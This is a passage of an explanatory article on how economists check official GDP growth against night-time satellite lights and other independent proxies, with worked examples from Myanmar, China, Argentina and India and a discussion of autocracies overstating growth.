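# Checking Official Growth Figures from Outside: Night Lights, Trade Records, Electricity and the Case of a Hidden AI Boom

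## Why would a government misreport growth, and what counts as an independent check?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Only final goods and services count, so that nothing is counted twice; the price of a loaf, for example, already includes the flour. When people say that an economy is growing, they nearly always mean its GDP. The agency that calculates GDP usually belongs to the government whose performance the figure measures, and some governments misreport it. Economists have therefore looked for evidence that a government does not control, or cannot easily fake, to check the official number, such as light that satellites record at night, trading partners' customs records, electricity use and freight. Most of this work asks whether an economy grew less than its government announced. Far fewer researchers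 have asked whether an economy grew more, but that question now has practical importance because artificial intelligence (AI) might drive a sudden expansion that a state or a company would prefer to conceal.

### How the figure comes about

A statistical agency can calculate GDP in three ways, according to *Measuring GDP* by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and holds them to standards for the data they send it. The agency can add up value added (each producer's sales minus what it spent on inputs), spending by final buyers, or the wages, profits and other incomes that production generated. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) describes the data as coming from surveys, censuses, banks, utilities, transport companies and lower tiers of government. Nobody observes GDP directly, and the English judge Picken stressed in *Palladian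 Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), a case about Argentina's growth figures, that any GDP number is an estimate and that the method fundamentally affects the result.

Statisticians first calculate GDP in current prices, which is called nominal GDP. If nominal GDP rises by 10% and prices also rise by 10%, the country has produced nothing extra. To get real GDP, statisticians divide nominal GDP by a price index called the deflator. For small changes, real growth is roughly nominal growth minus the rise in the deflator. India's nominal GDP grew 10.3% in the year to April–June 2026 and its real GDP grew 7.8%, so the deflator rose about 2.5%. For a given rate of nominal growth, lowering the deflator's rise by one percentage point adds about one point to real growth.

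### Where a figure can bend

The first weak spot is the data that go into growth figures, and China is the best-documented case. Local statistical bureaus there are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics, but *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that local governments pay for them and decide who gets promoted. Local governments are also rewarded for hitting growth targets. Caixin's *What's Behind China's Mass Fabrication of Official Figures?* (2017) describes a county in Hunan where 39 companies reported 4.4 billion yuan of output when the real figure was 580 million. At the provincial level, Liaoning admitted inflating its GDP by about 20% from 2011 to 2014, and Inner Mongolia said that about 40% of its reported industrial output for 2016 did not exist, according to South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese officials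 are suddenly coming clean over cooking the books*.

China's national statistics bureau knows that provinces overstate their GDP, and it adjusts their figures down, so the overstatement doesn't pass straight into the national figure. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly acknowledged the problem. From the mid-2000s, the provinces' GDP figures added up to about 5% more than the national total, and all of the excess was in industry. The accuracy of China's official GDP therefore depends on whether the bureau's correction is large enough. Chen and colleagues think it was about right until 2007–8 and too small afterwards.

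Understating inflation raises reported real growth wherever statisticians use the price index to deflate output, even if the nominal figures are accurate. It also saves a government money on inflation-linked debt. Argentina reported inflation of 9.5% for 2011, while independent economists put it at 23%, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentina the cost of under reporting inflation*.

Honest statisticians can also disagree by a wide margin. India recently switched its manufacturing accounts to double deflation, which adjusts outputs and inputs for inflation using separate price indexes. Press Information Bureau's *Understanding Q1 2026-27 GDP Estimates* (2026), the Indian government's defence of the new figures, gives a worked example. Output rises from 1,000 to 1,200 and inputs from 800 to 976, so nominal value added rises from 200 to 224, a gain of 12%. Output prices rise 10% and input prices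 14%. At the old prices, output is 1,091 and inputs are 856, so real value added is 235, a gain of 17.5%. India's previous method, which deflated value added by output prices alone, would give 204, a gain of under 2%.

The method behind India's new GDP series is sound and international guidance prefers it, as Pronab Sen, India's first chief statistician, acknowledges in BasisPoint Insight's *India's New GDP Series Is a Black Box Without the Underlying Data* (2026). But Sen objects that the method needs an enormous stock of input prices, which the agency has not published, so nobody outside can tell whether they exist. In January, before the switch, Maiorano (2026) argued in *Measuring India's Economic Growth* that low wholesale prices were skewing the old deflator, and noted that the IMF had cut its rating of the country's accounts to a C. These criticisms concern method and disclosure and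 are not evidence of fraud.

Officials can also alter the finished total. Outsiders rarely see a figure both before and after it is adjusted, so researchers look for statistical signs of tampering. VoxChina's *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* presents a test borrowed from accounting, where suspiciously few companies report earnings just below a threshold that matters to them. Among provinces with a growth target of 8%, reported growth of 7.9% should be about as common as 8.1%. If 7.9% hardly ever appears, officials are probably raising figures to meet the target.

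A total can also move because the agency changes its base year, the year whose prices it uses to value output. Argentina did this in March 2014. The country had issued securities that paid out only if real growth beat a preset path, which was 3.22% for 2013. A draft budget had set money aside for the payment, but the new series showed growth of 2.93%, and Argentina paid nothing. Investors sued and alleged bad faith. Picken found for them on the wording of the contract and expressly declined to decide the bad-faith claim. Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) records the end of Argentina's attempts to appeal. The revision saved the government money, but it may also have made the figures more accurate. The IMF had itself demanded the new base year because it believed the old series overstated GDP, which makes it hard to treat the revision as evidence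 of manipulation.

### Reasons to look bigger, and reasons to look smaller

Political survival is the most general motive for overstating growth. Voters punish slow growth. In an autocracy, Martinez argues, discontented people can learn from a bad enough figure that others are discontented too, or the ruler can lose the army's support. Democratic governments face the same temptation, as he told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), but a free press and an independent legislature restrain them. His comparison of reported growth with night lights suggests that autocracies exaggerate more.

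Growth targets and officials' careers also give governments reason to overstate growth. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* (2025), by a research firm that has long disputed China's figures, adds that a reputation for fast growth attracts foreign capital, discourages citizens from moving their money abroad, and makes other governments more hesitant to start a dispute. Governments also have reason to overstate GDP because lenders watch debt as a share of it. BasisPoint Insight's *India's New CPI–GDP Series Resets the Lens on Growth and Inflation* points out that a lower GDP raises that share even if the government borrows nothing more. For a country with debt at 60% of GDP, a 7% downward revision to GDP, about the size of India's latest, raises the ratio to 64.5%.

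The motives for hiding growth are less familiar, and the most closely studied is foreign aid. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, offers grants and cheap loans partly based on whether national income per head is below a threshold. Galiani, Knack and colleagues, in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, find that aid from all donors, as a share of national income, falls by about 59% on average once a country crosses the threshold. A finance ministry just under it therefore has an incentive not to record extra income. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, call this "aid-seeking data management", and Martinez credits them with evidence of it around the threshold in countries that depend heavily on aid.

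Below the national level, taxes can be a reason to understate output. A business that hides sales from the tax office is unlikely to report them to a statistician, and a province that must share revenue with the capital may want to look poor. In the mid-1990s, the GDP figures reported by Chinese provinces added up to 4 to 6% less than the national bureau's figure, though patchy coverage of small firms could produce the same shortfall.

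A government may also understate its output to hide its strength. A state that is arming has an obvious reason to leave military production out of its published accounts, and a government may even want its whole economy to look smaller. In 2014 a World Bank study compared economies by what money buys in each country instead of by market exchange rates. It put China's economy at 87% of the size of the United States' in 2011, according to one economist's calculation reported by CBS News, and 15% larger than earlier estimates. China's statistics bureau had taken part in the study but refused to endorse the result. The Financial Times, in *China tried to undermine economic report*, quoted a participant who said that Chinese officials had "begged and threatened for a whole year", and attributed this to their reluctance to face the pressure that comes with being the largest economy. Caixin's *China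 as Responsible Stakeholder or Just 'Guest'?* (2014) repeated the account to Chinese readers. The dispute was over a conversion method, and nobody falsified a growth rate, but it shows that a government can want its economy to look small even while it wants to report fast growth.

A government must also know the true growth rate to conceal it deliberately. Rhodium Group doubts that Beijing does, because compiling national accounts is so laborious that a secret second set is very unlikely. It thinks the leadership probably has no idea how far the official figure is off. If Rhodium is right, a government could miss a boom in its own economy because its surveys failed to catch it. Outsiders could not tell from the published figure alone whether the government had lied or made this mistake. "Hidden growth" here therefore means growth that took place but is missing from the published figures,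 whether or not the omission was deliberate.

### What makes a check worth having

To catch either error, an outsider needs to measure something besides GDP. A proxy is a measurable quantity that moves with output and can stand in for it. For example, if factories that make 5% more goods usually draw about 5% more power, their meter readings are a proxy for production. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If 10% more light goes with 3% more GDP, the elasticity of GDP with respect to light is 0.3.

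Multiplying the change in a proxy by its elasticity gives a predicted growth rate. If the elasticity of output with respect to night lights is 0.3, a country whose lights brightened by 20% should have grown by about 6%. If its government announced 9%, the three-point gap needs explaining, though the explanation may be innocent. The gap's value as evidence depends on whether the proxy's source is outside the government's control, whether its relation to output is stable, whether its noise is small compared with the suspected error, and whether the data arrive in time.

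Whether a source counts as independent depends on who is suspected of misreporting. Chen and colleagues check provincial GDP against night lights, national tax revenue, electricity consumption, rail freight, exports and imports. Apart from the lights, these are largely Chinese official numbers. Provincial officials have less control over them than over their own GDP reports, so they are a reasonable check on a province but a much weaker check on the central government. Private sources inside a country can also come under government pressure. Argentina, for example, fined economists and consultancies for publishing higher inflation estimates than the official ones.

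Stability is harder to establish. Chen and colleagues estimate how their indicators related to provincial GDP before 2008, when they consider the figures sound, and then use the indicators alone to estimate GDP in later years. This assumes that a unit of output needed about as much electricity and freight in 2015 as in 2007. If the economy had shifted towards services in between, the model would underestimate GDP and make accurate official figures look inflated. A second method, based on value-added tax, produced very similar corrections province by province. This agreement is reassuring, but it is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because both methods use tax receipts.

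Noise in a proxy limits how small an exaggeration it can detect. Suppose that a proxy's prediction for a single year is typically off by 3 points in either direction. It can expose a claim that is 6 points too high, since that is twice the typical error, but a one-point exaggeration can't be distinguished from noise. If the errors are independent, the average of n observations is typically off by only 3/√n points, so a steady one-point exaggeration is twice the typical error after (2 × 3 / 1)² = 36 observations. A study that pools 179 countries over 17 years, as Martinez does, has far more than 36 observations, but a check on one country's growth last year has only one.

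A check that only covers last year's growth may come too late. Argentina's agency published quarterly GDP about three months after the quarter ended. To serve as a warning, a check needs a shorter publication lag, which is the time between an economic event and the data that record it. A slower check can still correct the record. The IMF had been demanding better figures from Argentina since 2011, and it did not describe a revised GDP series as broadly in line with international standards until August 2016 (IMF 2016).

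A source can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. The economist Alberto Cavallo used prices posted by online shops to expose Argentina's inflation figures. The statistics agency does not control these prices, and researchers can collect them every day. A little noise in them hardly mattered, because the official rate was more than 13 points below the independent estimates. Online prices would be just as independent and quick to collect for checking India's deflator, but small gaps would be hard to interpret. Consumer prices rose 3.9% in a quarter when the deflator rose 2.5% and wholesale prices rose more than 9%. The three indices cover different things, so they diverge even when the government reports them honestly, and a gap of a point or two between shop prices and the deflator would not show misreporting.

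### The opposite error

The earlier work that Martinez reviews usually examines whether governments exaggerate growth. Of the eight studies he cites on whether China's growth figures can be trusted, three argue that the figures were exaggerated, while five find no evidence of manipulation or suggest that growth may even have been understated. A concealed boom would be a case of under-reporting, and fewer studies have set out to look for that across countries, as Kerner and colleagues did with aid.

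The same checks can be run in reverse to look for hidden growth, though they may not be enough to detect it. The gap is official growth minus the elasticity times the proxy's growth. In the example above, it was 9 − 0.3 × 20, or +3, which suggests overstatement. If the same country had announced 2%, the gap would have been −4, which suggests hidden growth.

Night lights can mislead when output leaves little physical trace. Suppose an economy grows by 6%, all of it from activity that adds no light. If the government truthfully reports 6%, the official figure exceeds the satellite-based estimate by 6 percentage points, and an honest statistics office appears to have exaggerated. If the government reports zero, the official figure matches the estimate and the concealed boom goes undetected.

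The two kinds of misreporting also differ in how hard it is to evade an independent check. A government that exaggerates growth has to light up places where nothing happens to make satellite data match its figures. A government that hides a boom has to keep real activity dark, indoors, or within a category of trade that nobody abroad examines closely, which may be easy for some kinds of output.

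## How do economists estimate growth from night lights?

Economists measure how much a country's night lights brightened over several years, then estimate its GDP growth from the growth that has usually accompanied that much brightening in other countries. The estimates are reasonable on average across many countries but rough for any single country, partly because of the satellite sensors.

### What the satellites record

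Most of this research uses images from the US Air Force's Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), whose sensors were designed to detect clouds by moonlight but also picked up the lights of towns. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil believed that their 2012 paper, *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, was the first to use these images to measure growth in real income. Each satellite passed over every place on Earth once a night, between 8:30 and 10 pm local time. Government scientists discard nights with cloud, bright moonlight, late sunsets in summer, aurora or forest fires, and average the rest into one map a year. A typical spot has about 39 usable nights. The map gives each cell, a little under one square kilometre at the equator, a whole number from 0 (dark) to 63.

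Once a cell in a bright city centre reaches 63, the maximum value, it stays there however much brighter the area gets. Researchers call this saturation or top-coding. Only 0.1% of cells worldwide have reached the maximum, but 1.6% of those in the Netherlands have. The satellites' amplification also changed from time to time, and the data don't record the setting, so a city can seem to brighten just because the amplification increased.

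Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, describe further faults in the DMSP data. The images are blurred, so light from a town spills into dark cells nearby. Nobody calibrated one satellite against the next. The orbits also drift as the satellites age. F18 passed over at about 8 pm in 2012 but at about 5 pm by 2019, which made it useless for night-time work. Scientists have extended the series past 2013 by using the ageing satellites' other daily pass, at about 3 am.

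The Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), a newer sensor with data since 2012, avoids most of this. Directly below the satellite, it is 45 times more spatially precise than DMSP. It can also record dim villages and bright city centres at once, because the brightness it can measure spans almost seven orders of magnitude, compared with two for DMSP. But VIIRS passes over at about 1:30 am. Henderson and colleagues had reasoned that people need light for nearly everything they consume in the evening. Most of that consumption is over by the time VIIRS passes, so it mainly records lighting that stays on all night, such as street lamps.

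A light also has to be very bright for DMSP to detect it. Gibson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took banks of 1,000-watt sodium lamps, the kind that light large warehouses, into dark wilderness and pointed them skyward with reflectors. DMSP detected them on only half the nights.

### From brightness to GDP

Henderson and colleagues assume that official growth equals true growth plus a random error, and that growth in recorded light equals true growth multiplied by a constant, β, plus noise. The noise comes partly from the sensors and partly from the mix of industries. In their example, extra steel and extra software both add to GDP, but the steel adds more visible light.

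Nobody observes true growth, so economists regress official GDP on light. The main regression covers 188 countries from 1992 to 2008 and works in logarithms, which makes the coefficient an elasticity. Each country has its own constant, so the regression compares Bangladesh with itself in other years and not with Canada, which is darker on average because it is much less crowded. Each year also has its own constant, which absorbs anything that changed everywhere at once, such as a world recession or a more sensitive satellite. The sample excludes Bahrain and Singapore, where too many cells had saturated, and Equatorial Guinea, where nearly all the light comes from oil producers burning off gas.

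The estimated elasticity is 0.277. Comparing only the start of the period (1992–93) with the end (2005–06) gives 0.320, and the same comparison for low- and middle-income countries alone gives 0.327. Later studies take their figure of "about 0.3" from these estimates.

*Lost in Translation?* (2025), a review of how economists use night lights, disputes the use of a constant for each year to correct for differences between satellites, because this works only if those differences are random. When researchers give each satellite its own constant, the constants are statistically significant, which suggests that the differences are systematic.

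Under the model's assumptions, using official GDP to calibrate a check on official GDP is not circular. Random errors in GDP, the quantity the regression predicts, scatter the points more widely but do not bias the slope of the line. Henderson and colleagues also found no significant difference in slope between countries with good statistics and countries with poor ones. However, the errors in GDP must be unrelated to light. Exaggeration that rises with growth would violate this condition, and the autocracy gradient suggests that exaggeration does rise with growth in less democratic countries.

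### Averaging two unreliable numbers

Henderson and colleagues did not set out to catch governments lying. They wanted better growth estimates for countries with weak statistical offices, and their method was to average the official figure with the one that lights predict:

best estimate = w × official growth + (1 − w) × growth predicted from lights

The weight w depends on how wrong each number tends to be. Suppose the error in official growth has variance A and the error in the lights prediction has variance B. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the combined error is w²A + (1 − w)²B. This is smallest when w = B / (A + B), so the less reliable number gets the smaller weight.

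Finding A and B requires an assumption, because the model has four unknowns and the data provide only three facts: how much official growth varies between countries, how much light growth varies, and how closely the two move together. The authors split 113 low- and middle-income countries by the World Bank's rating of their statistics, with 83 in the better group and 30 in the worse group. They assume that 90% of the variance in official growth in the better group is real. Official growth varies more in the worse group, and they attribute the extra variance to error.

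For those 30 countries, A is 0.037 and B is 0.0347, so the weight on official growth is 0.0347 / (0.037 + 0.0347) = 0.484. The weights are nearly equal because the two growth estimates are about equally unreliable. In the better group, A is only 0.006, so official growth gets a weight of 0.85.

These variances are for total growth over 13 years, so taking their square roots and dividing by 13 gives the typical error in annual growth. The official growth rate of a country in the bottom group is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points a year, the lights prediction by about 1.4, and the official rate of a better-rated country by about 0.6.

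Myanmar, then under military rule, has the largest correction of the 30 countries. The calculation uses log growth, the natural logarithm of the later figure divided by the earlier one, because the values for each year add up to the total for the whole period.

1. Myanmar's recorded light rose by about 17% between 1992–93 and 2005–06, to work back from the published prediction. In logs that is 0.159.
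2. The regression predicts log GDP growth of 0.365 + 0.327 × 0.159 = 0.417 over the 13 years. Dividing by 13 gives 0.0321, or 3.26% a year.
3. The government reported 10.02% a year, which is 0.0955 in logs.
4. The weighted average is 0.484 × 0.0955 + 0.516 × 0.0321 = 0.0628, or 6.48% a year.

Myanmar's economy became about 3.5 times as large in 13 years according to the official figures, and about 2.3 times as large according to the combined estimate. The gap between the official growth rate and the lights prediction is roughly three times what would be expected from the model's error variances for a country with poor statistics, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues remark that the regime "would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth". Vietnam reported growth of 7.6% against a lights prediction of 5.8%, but that gap is within the normal range and is not evidence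 of misreporting.

The 0.365 in step 2 is the growth the regression predicts for a country whose recorded light did not change, equivalent to 2.85% a year. Multiplying light growth by 0.3 leaves this out, so the result can be used to compare countries but not to estimate a single country's growth rate.

The same constant explains a correction in the other direction. Burundi reported that its economy shrank by 0.71% a year, lights predict growth of 2.89%, and the average is 1.13%. The prediction is barely above the constant of 2.85%, which means that Burundi's lights hardly changed. Nearly all of the upward correction comes from what other countries with flat lights reported, so it is weak evidence of hidden growth in Burundi. Burundi also had a civil war in those years, which may well have made its accounts unreliable and shrunk its economy.

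The weight of 0.484 on official growth for the bottom 30 is less certain than three decimal places imply. It would be 0.56 if the better-rated countries' figures were perfect, and 0.26 if only 60% of the variance in those figures were real. A bigger worry is the assumption that true growth varies equally in both groups. The bottom group includes Angola, Liberia and Rwanda, where war and recovery probably made true growth vary more than elsewhere. If so, the model treats some real variation as measurement error and gives the lights too much weight. The economists Xi Chen and William Nordhaus, using a similar method in parallel work, gave lights a lower weight.

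More important for anyone looking for a boom, the method pulls every growth prediction towards the average. In the paper's preferred estimates β is 1.15, so light grows slightly faster than true income. Without noise, 1% more light would therefore predict about 0.87% more GDP. The regression predicts only about 0.3% more because nearly two thirds of the variance in light growth is noise, and a sensible prediction discounts a noisy signal. On these figures, only about 36% of a country's departure from average growth shows up in the lights prediction.

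Suppose the average country grows by 4% a year and one country really grows by 10%. The estimate from lights would be about 6% for that country. If its government reports the true 10%, it will seem to have exaggerated by 4 points. If it hides the boom and reports 4%, the gap will be about 2 points, and even countries with good accounts typically show a gap of about 1.5 points. So six points of hidden growth a year, kept up for 13 years, would barely stand out.

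### How much the lights explain

Henderson and colleagues' main regression explains 77% of the variation in GDP within countries over time. Gibson and colleagues point out that this figure includes the variation explained by the year constants. Most economies grow in most years, so a regression using only the year can already account for much of a country's GDP path. When they exclude that contribution, the share falls to 21%. Henderson and colleagues had reported both figures, but the larger one makes the lights look far more informative than they are. The smaller one is the right figure to use when checking one government's statistics, because the question is whether that country did better or worse than the year alone would suggest.

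Some of the 79% of variation that lights don't explain is error in official GDP. But lights can miss a lot even when the accounts are fairly good. During the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's GDP fell by 13% between 1997 and 1998, while its recorded light fell by 6%. With an elasticity of 0.277, that implies a fall in GDP of less than 2%. Lights track changes over long periods better. Between 1992 and 2008, South Korea's GDP rose by 119% and its average brightness by 72%, while North Korea's brightness fell by 7%.

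Lights are much better at showing how rich a place is than how fast it is growing. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 173 countries at a single date and found an elasticity of about 0.85, with light explaining around 90% of the differences in GDP. For changes within countries from 1992 to 2019, the elasticity was about 0.25, and in data that follow countries over shorter intervals it was 0.15 to 0.17. The gap is wider for smaller areas. Gibson and colleagues cite three studies of counties, states and provinces in the United States and China where the elasticity between places was 10 to 28 times the elasticity over time. Applying an elasticity between places to a change in light over time would therefore greatly overstate growth.

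The elasticity also depends on the size of the area, which matters for checks on provincial governments. Using VIIRS data for 2012 to 2019, Gibson and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.18 across Chinese counties and 0.66 when they combined the same counties into provinces. In the United States, the elasticity fell from 0.18 for counties to 0.07 for states, and the state estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. They attribute the difference to how closely GDP follows light in cities. In China, it does so more closely in urban cores than elsewhere, and urban cores have more influence on the combined figures because they are larger. In the United States, the relationship is about the same in urban cores as elsewhere.

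Many studies ignore this and use the elasticity of 0.3. One estimated that light in Indian districts fell by 12 percentage points when the government abolished most banknotes in 2016, and multiplied by 0.3 to get an output loss of 3.6 points. Gibson and colleagues' most local estimates for China and Indonesia are around 0.1. That elasticity would make the Indian loss 1.2 points, though it may not hold for India either.

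### Lit area, brightness and LEDs

A place can give off more light because more of its land is lit or because the lit land is brighter. Gibson and colleagues separated the two for 3,109 US counties between 2012 and 2019. The elasticity of GDP was 0.27 with respect to lit area and 0.03 with respect to the average brightness of that area. The standard error of the brightness estimate was as large as the estimate itself, so the true elasticity could easily be zero.

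They illustrate this with farmers in Iowa who earn more after grain prices rise. The farmers eat out more often, so the local diner stays open until 9 pm and puts fluorescent tubes over some outdoor tables. The satellite misses all of this because the tubes are too weak and go off hours before it passes. But the farmers also buy winter homes in Arizona. Building sites there keep security lights on all night, and the new suburbs then get street lamps, so the satellite records light where the land used to be dark. Night lights therefore capture construction on new ground best, while growth inside existing buildings and districts is much harder to see.

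Lit land also rarely goes dark again, so the link between light and GDP could differ between rises and falls in light. Henderson and colleagues tested for this difference and found none, with elasticities of about 0.27 in both directions. Gibson and colleagues did find one in the US counties, where the elasticity was 0.14 when light rose above its usual level and 0.22 when it fell below. In a rich country, then, an unusual rise in light is a weaker sign of a change in GDP than an unusual fall.

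In the United States, light and output have even moved in opposite directions. Between 2012 and 2019, the average county's GDP grew by 1.35% a year, while its light fell by 0.22% a year in the standard VIIRS series and by 2.76% in Black Marble, NASA's own version of the data. Both versions use the same satellite, so processing alone creates a gap of 2.5 percentage points a year, which is more than the economy's growth rate. These averages give every county equal weight, regardless of its size. For whole states, light fell by 0.88% a year in Black Marble and by 0.23% in the standard series, though the second figure does not differ significantly from zero. The county elasticity can still be positive because the year constants remove the national decline, and counties whose light fell less than others' tended to grow more.

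Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are probably part of the explanation. VIIRS detects wavelengths from green to near-infrared, according to NASA's *Picturing Earth in a New Light*. White LEDs emit much of their light as blue, which falls outside that band. When a city replaces its old sodium lamps with LEDs, a street can look just as bright to pedestrians but darker in the satellite data. Constants for each year can absorb the worldwide pace of replacement, but a country that switches faster than the rest will look as though its economy has weakened.

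Physics Today's *Brightness of the night sky is volatile* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* by Tian Li, Zhe Zhu and colleagues, who used nightly Black Marble data from 2014 to 2022. Their algorithm identified when each location's light began to rise or fall, and whether the change was abrupt or gradual. Brightening added 34% to the world's 2014 level of light and dimming removed 18%, for a net rise of 16%. NASA gives the 34% as the overall increase, but that figure leaves out the dimming.

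France dimmed by 33% over the period, the United Kingdom by 22% and the Netherlands by 21%. NASA links these declines to LEDs and energy saving, and notes a further sharp drop across Europe during the 2022 energy crisis. With an elasticity of 0.3, a 33% loss of light would imply that French GDP was about 11% lower than if the lights had held steady. Nothing in the study suggests an economic loss on that scale. On the US East Coast, where light also fell, the researchers attribute the dimming to both LEDs and economic restructuring, so some of it may reflect real economic decline, but economists can't tell how much from brightness alone.

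The study also shows that annual averages hide much of the change. Nature Asia reports that 3.51 million square kilometres changed at least once. About half of that area changed only gradually, 14% only abruptly, and 35% both ways. (Mersereau (2026), in *Earth's nighttime lights are rapidly changing, study shows*, gives 19 million square kilometres for gradual change alone, which presumably counts the same ground each time it changed.) A new industrial site and a months-long power cut in the same province can cancel out in a yearly total. Nightly data show the two separately and could date the start of a building boom, if the agencies release the data quickly enough.

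### Repairing the record

Economists have been slow to give up DMSP, partly because growth research needs long series and VIIRS began only in 2012. *Lost in Translation?* counts an average of 27 economics articles a year using DMSP over the last three years it covers, against 18 using VIIRS, although VIIRS had overtaken DMSP in other disciplines about four years earlier. To get a longer series, several teams have tried to join the two records.

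Chiovelli and colleagues start with DMSP images that other researchers had already adjusted for differences between satellites. They correct for saturation by ranking the brightest cells using a few years in which the sensor did not saturate, then assigning them values from a statistical distribution that fits the brightest lights. They remove blur by estimating how much light spills into cells at the edge of dark land and subtracting it. They then train a machine-learning model on 2013, the one full year in which both systems produced data, to predict DMSP readings from VIIRS readings. Applying the model to later years gives a single series in DMSP's units. The published version ran from 1992 to 2023, and *Harmonized Nighttime Lights, 1992–2025* (2026) extends it to 2025.

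Other teams instead upgrade the old DMSP images to the newer VIIRS standard. TranSpread's *Deep learning extends global nighttime light history* (2026) describes an annual series for 1992 to 2024, made by sharpening DMSP images with a neural network. Its values explain 93% of the variation in real VIIRS data between provinces but only 66% between individual cells, and 54% in areas where DMSP had saturated. *A temporally consistent global 500 m-resolution monthly VIIRS-like nighttime light dataset* (Cheng, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar monthly series for the same years.

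These corrections help most with small areas. When Chiovelli and colleagues tracked African grid squares about 28 km wide, the link between changes in light and changes in schooling was roughly twice as strong with the corrected series. Across countries, the corrections made little difference to the elasticity, as one would expect, because blur mostly moves light between cells in the same country and so barely changes the national total.

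A better series also cannot recover light the sensor never detected. The diner's evening trade still ends before the satellite passes at 1:30 am, and the sensor still misses blue light from LEDs. Converting VIIRS data to match DMSP may also add a small error, because the model was fitted to data from 2013 and cities have been replacing their lamps since then.

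## Do autocracies overstate their growth?

Autocracies probably do overstate their growth, on average. Night lights are too noisy to check one country's growth in a single year, but with thousands of observations economists can test whether autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies for the same increase in light. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) finds that they do, using data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and concludes that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by approximately 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, an autocracy whose economy grew by 2% reports 2.7%.

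### What the regression compares

Martinez starts from Henderson and colleagues' regression of GDP on lights and adds a measure of autocracy. The measure comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries every year on political rights and civil liberties. He shifts the scale so that 0 is the freest score and 6 the least free. For each country and year, the equation is:

ln(GDP) = country constant + year constant + φ₀ ln(lights) + φ₁A + φ₂A² + φ₃(ln(lights) × A) + error

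The elasticity of GDP with respect to light is φ₀ + φ₃A, where A is the Freedom House score. So φ₀ is the elasticity in the freest countries, and φ₃, called the autocracy gradient when it is positive, is how much the elasticity rises with each point towards autocracy.

A steeper slope points to exaggeration. Suppose that light grows γ times as fast as true output everywhere. A country whose lights grew by L then really grew by L/γ, and an honest government reports that figure. A government that multiplies its growth by 1 + σ reports (1 + σ)L/γ. Dividing the exaggerating government's slope by the honest government's slope cancels γ and leaves 1 + σ, so estimating σ doesn't require knowing true growth in either country. For a country with score A, the overstatement σ is φ₃A/φ₀.

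This works only under the identifying assumption that the elasticity would not depend on how autocratic a country is if no country exaggerated its growth. Autocracies can still be darker, more rural or slower-growing than democracies, since the country constants and the separate terms in A absorb such differences. The assumption fails if an extra unit of output adds less light in autocracies than in democracies, because even autocracies that reported honestly would then have a steeper slope.

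The method is designed to detect proportional exaggeration. If a government added one percentage point to its reported growth every year, this would mainly affect the terms that contain only A. Martinez does not treat those terms as a measure of exaggeration because they also reflect real differences between regimes.

### From the coefficient to 35%

Martinez's draft of April 2018 covers 179 countries from 1992 to 2008 and estimates φ₀ at 0.238 and φ₃ at 0.012. Dividing φ₃ by φ₀ gives 0.05, so each point on the scale adds about 5% to reported growth, and the six points between the freest and least free countries add about 30%. If lights brighten by 10%, reported GDP rises by about 2.4% in the freest countries and about 3.1% in the least free. Other measures of democracy gave smaller figures, as low as 15%, so the draft put the inflation factor for the most authoritarian regimes between 1.15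 and 1.3.

The published version adds five years of data, and its coefficient is almost twice as large, at 0.022 according to *Martinez (2022)*, a web page that reports an attempt to reproduce the result. If the elasticity in the freest countries were still 0.238, each point on the Freedom House scale would add about 9%, and 35% would correspond to a difference of nearly four points. Freedom House calls countries below 2 "free" and those above 4 "not free", so four points is roughly the distance between a typical member of each group. This reconstruction is rough because the extra years may also have changed the baseline elasticity.

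The estimate also covers a different group: the draft's upper figure of 30% was for the most extreme regimes, while the 35% is for autocracies in general. The draft found an overstatement of only 11% when it compared all "not free" countries with "free" ones, and it could not distinguish "partially free" countries from free ones. Most of the difference came from the least free countries, where the estimate reached 39%. Both versions find that autocracies report more growth for the same increase in light, but the amount depends heavily on the years studied and on which countries count as autocracies.

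Dividing a particular dictatorship's reported growth rate by 1.35 would also be a mistake, because the estimate is relative to democracies, which may exaggerate as well. If democracies overstated growth by 5%, autocracies would overstate it by about 42%. The estimate is also an average over very different regimes. In the draft, civilian dictatorships exaggerated by 23%, while military and royal ones had significantly lower elasticities, perhaps because they can hold on to power through repression or oil money. The gradient was more than twice as large among countries that once had a communist government. An autocracy that reports 5% growth may have grown by 3.7%, as the average implies, or by the full 5%.

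Myanmar shows how much the choice of method matters for a single country. The draft's correction lowers its growth between 1992–93 and 2005–06 from about 10% a year to about 7%. (A footnote gives 6.3% and 4.9%, but it treats logarithms as percentages.) Henderson and colleagues predicted 3.3% from lights alone, almost four percentage points below the draft's corrected figure, although both estimates use the same satellite data.

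The adjustment is more useful for comparing groups of countries. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that official figures put only five democracies among the 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013, and that the correction raises the number to ten. People who cite the official rankings as evidence that authoritarian rule is good for growth may therefore be relying partly on exaggerated data.

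### When and where the gap appears

A steeper slope could have causes other than lying, so Martinez looks at places and times in which governments have more reason to lie. If lying explains the steeper slope, the slope should be even steeper there. The details below come from the 2018 draft. Several of the results are weak on their own, judging by their p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

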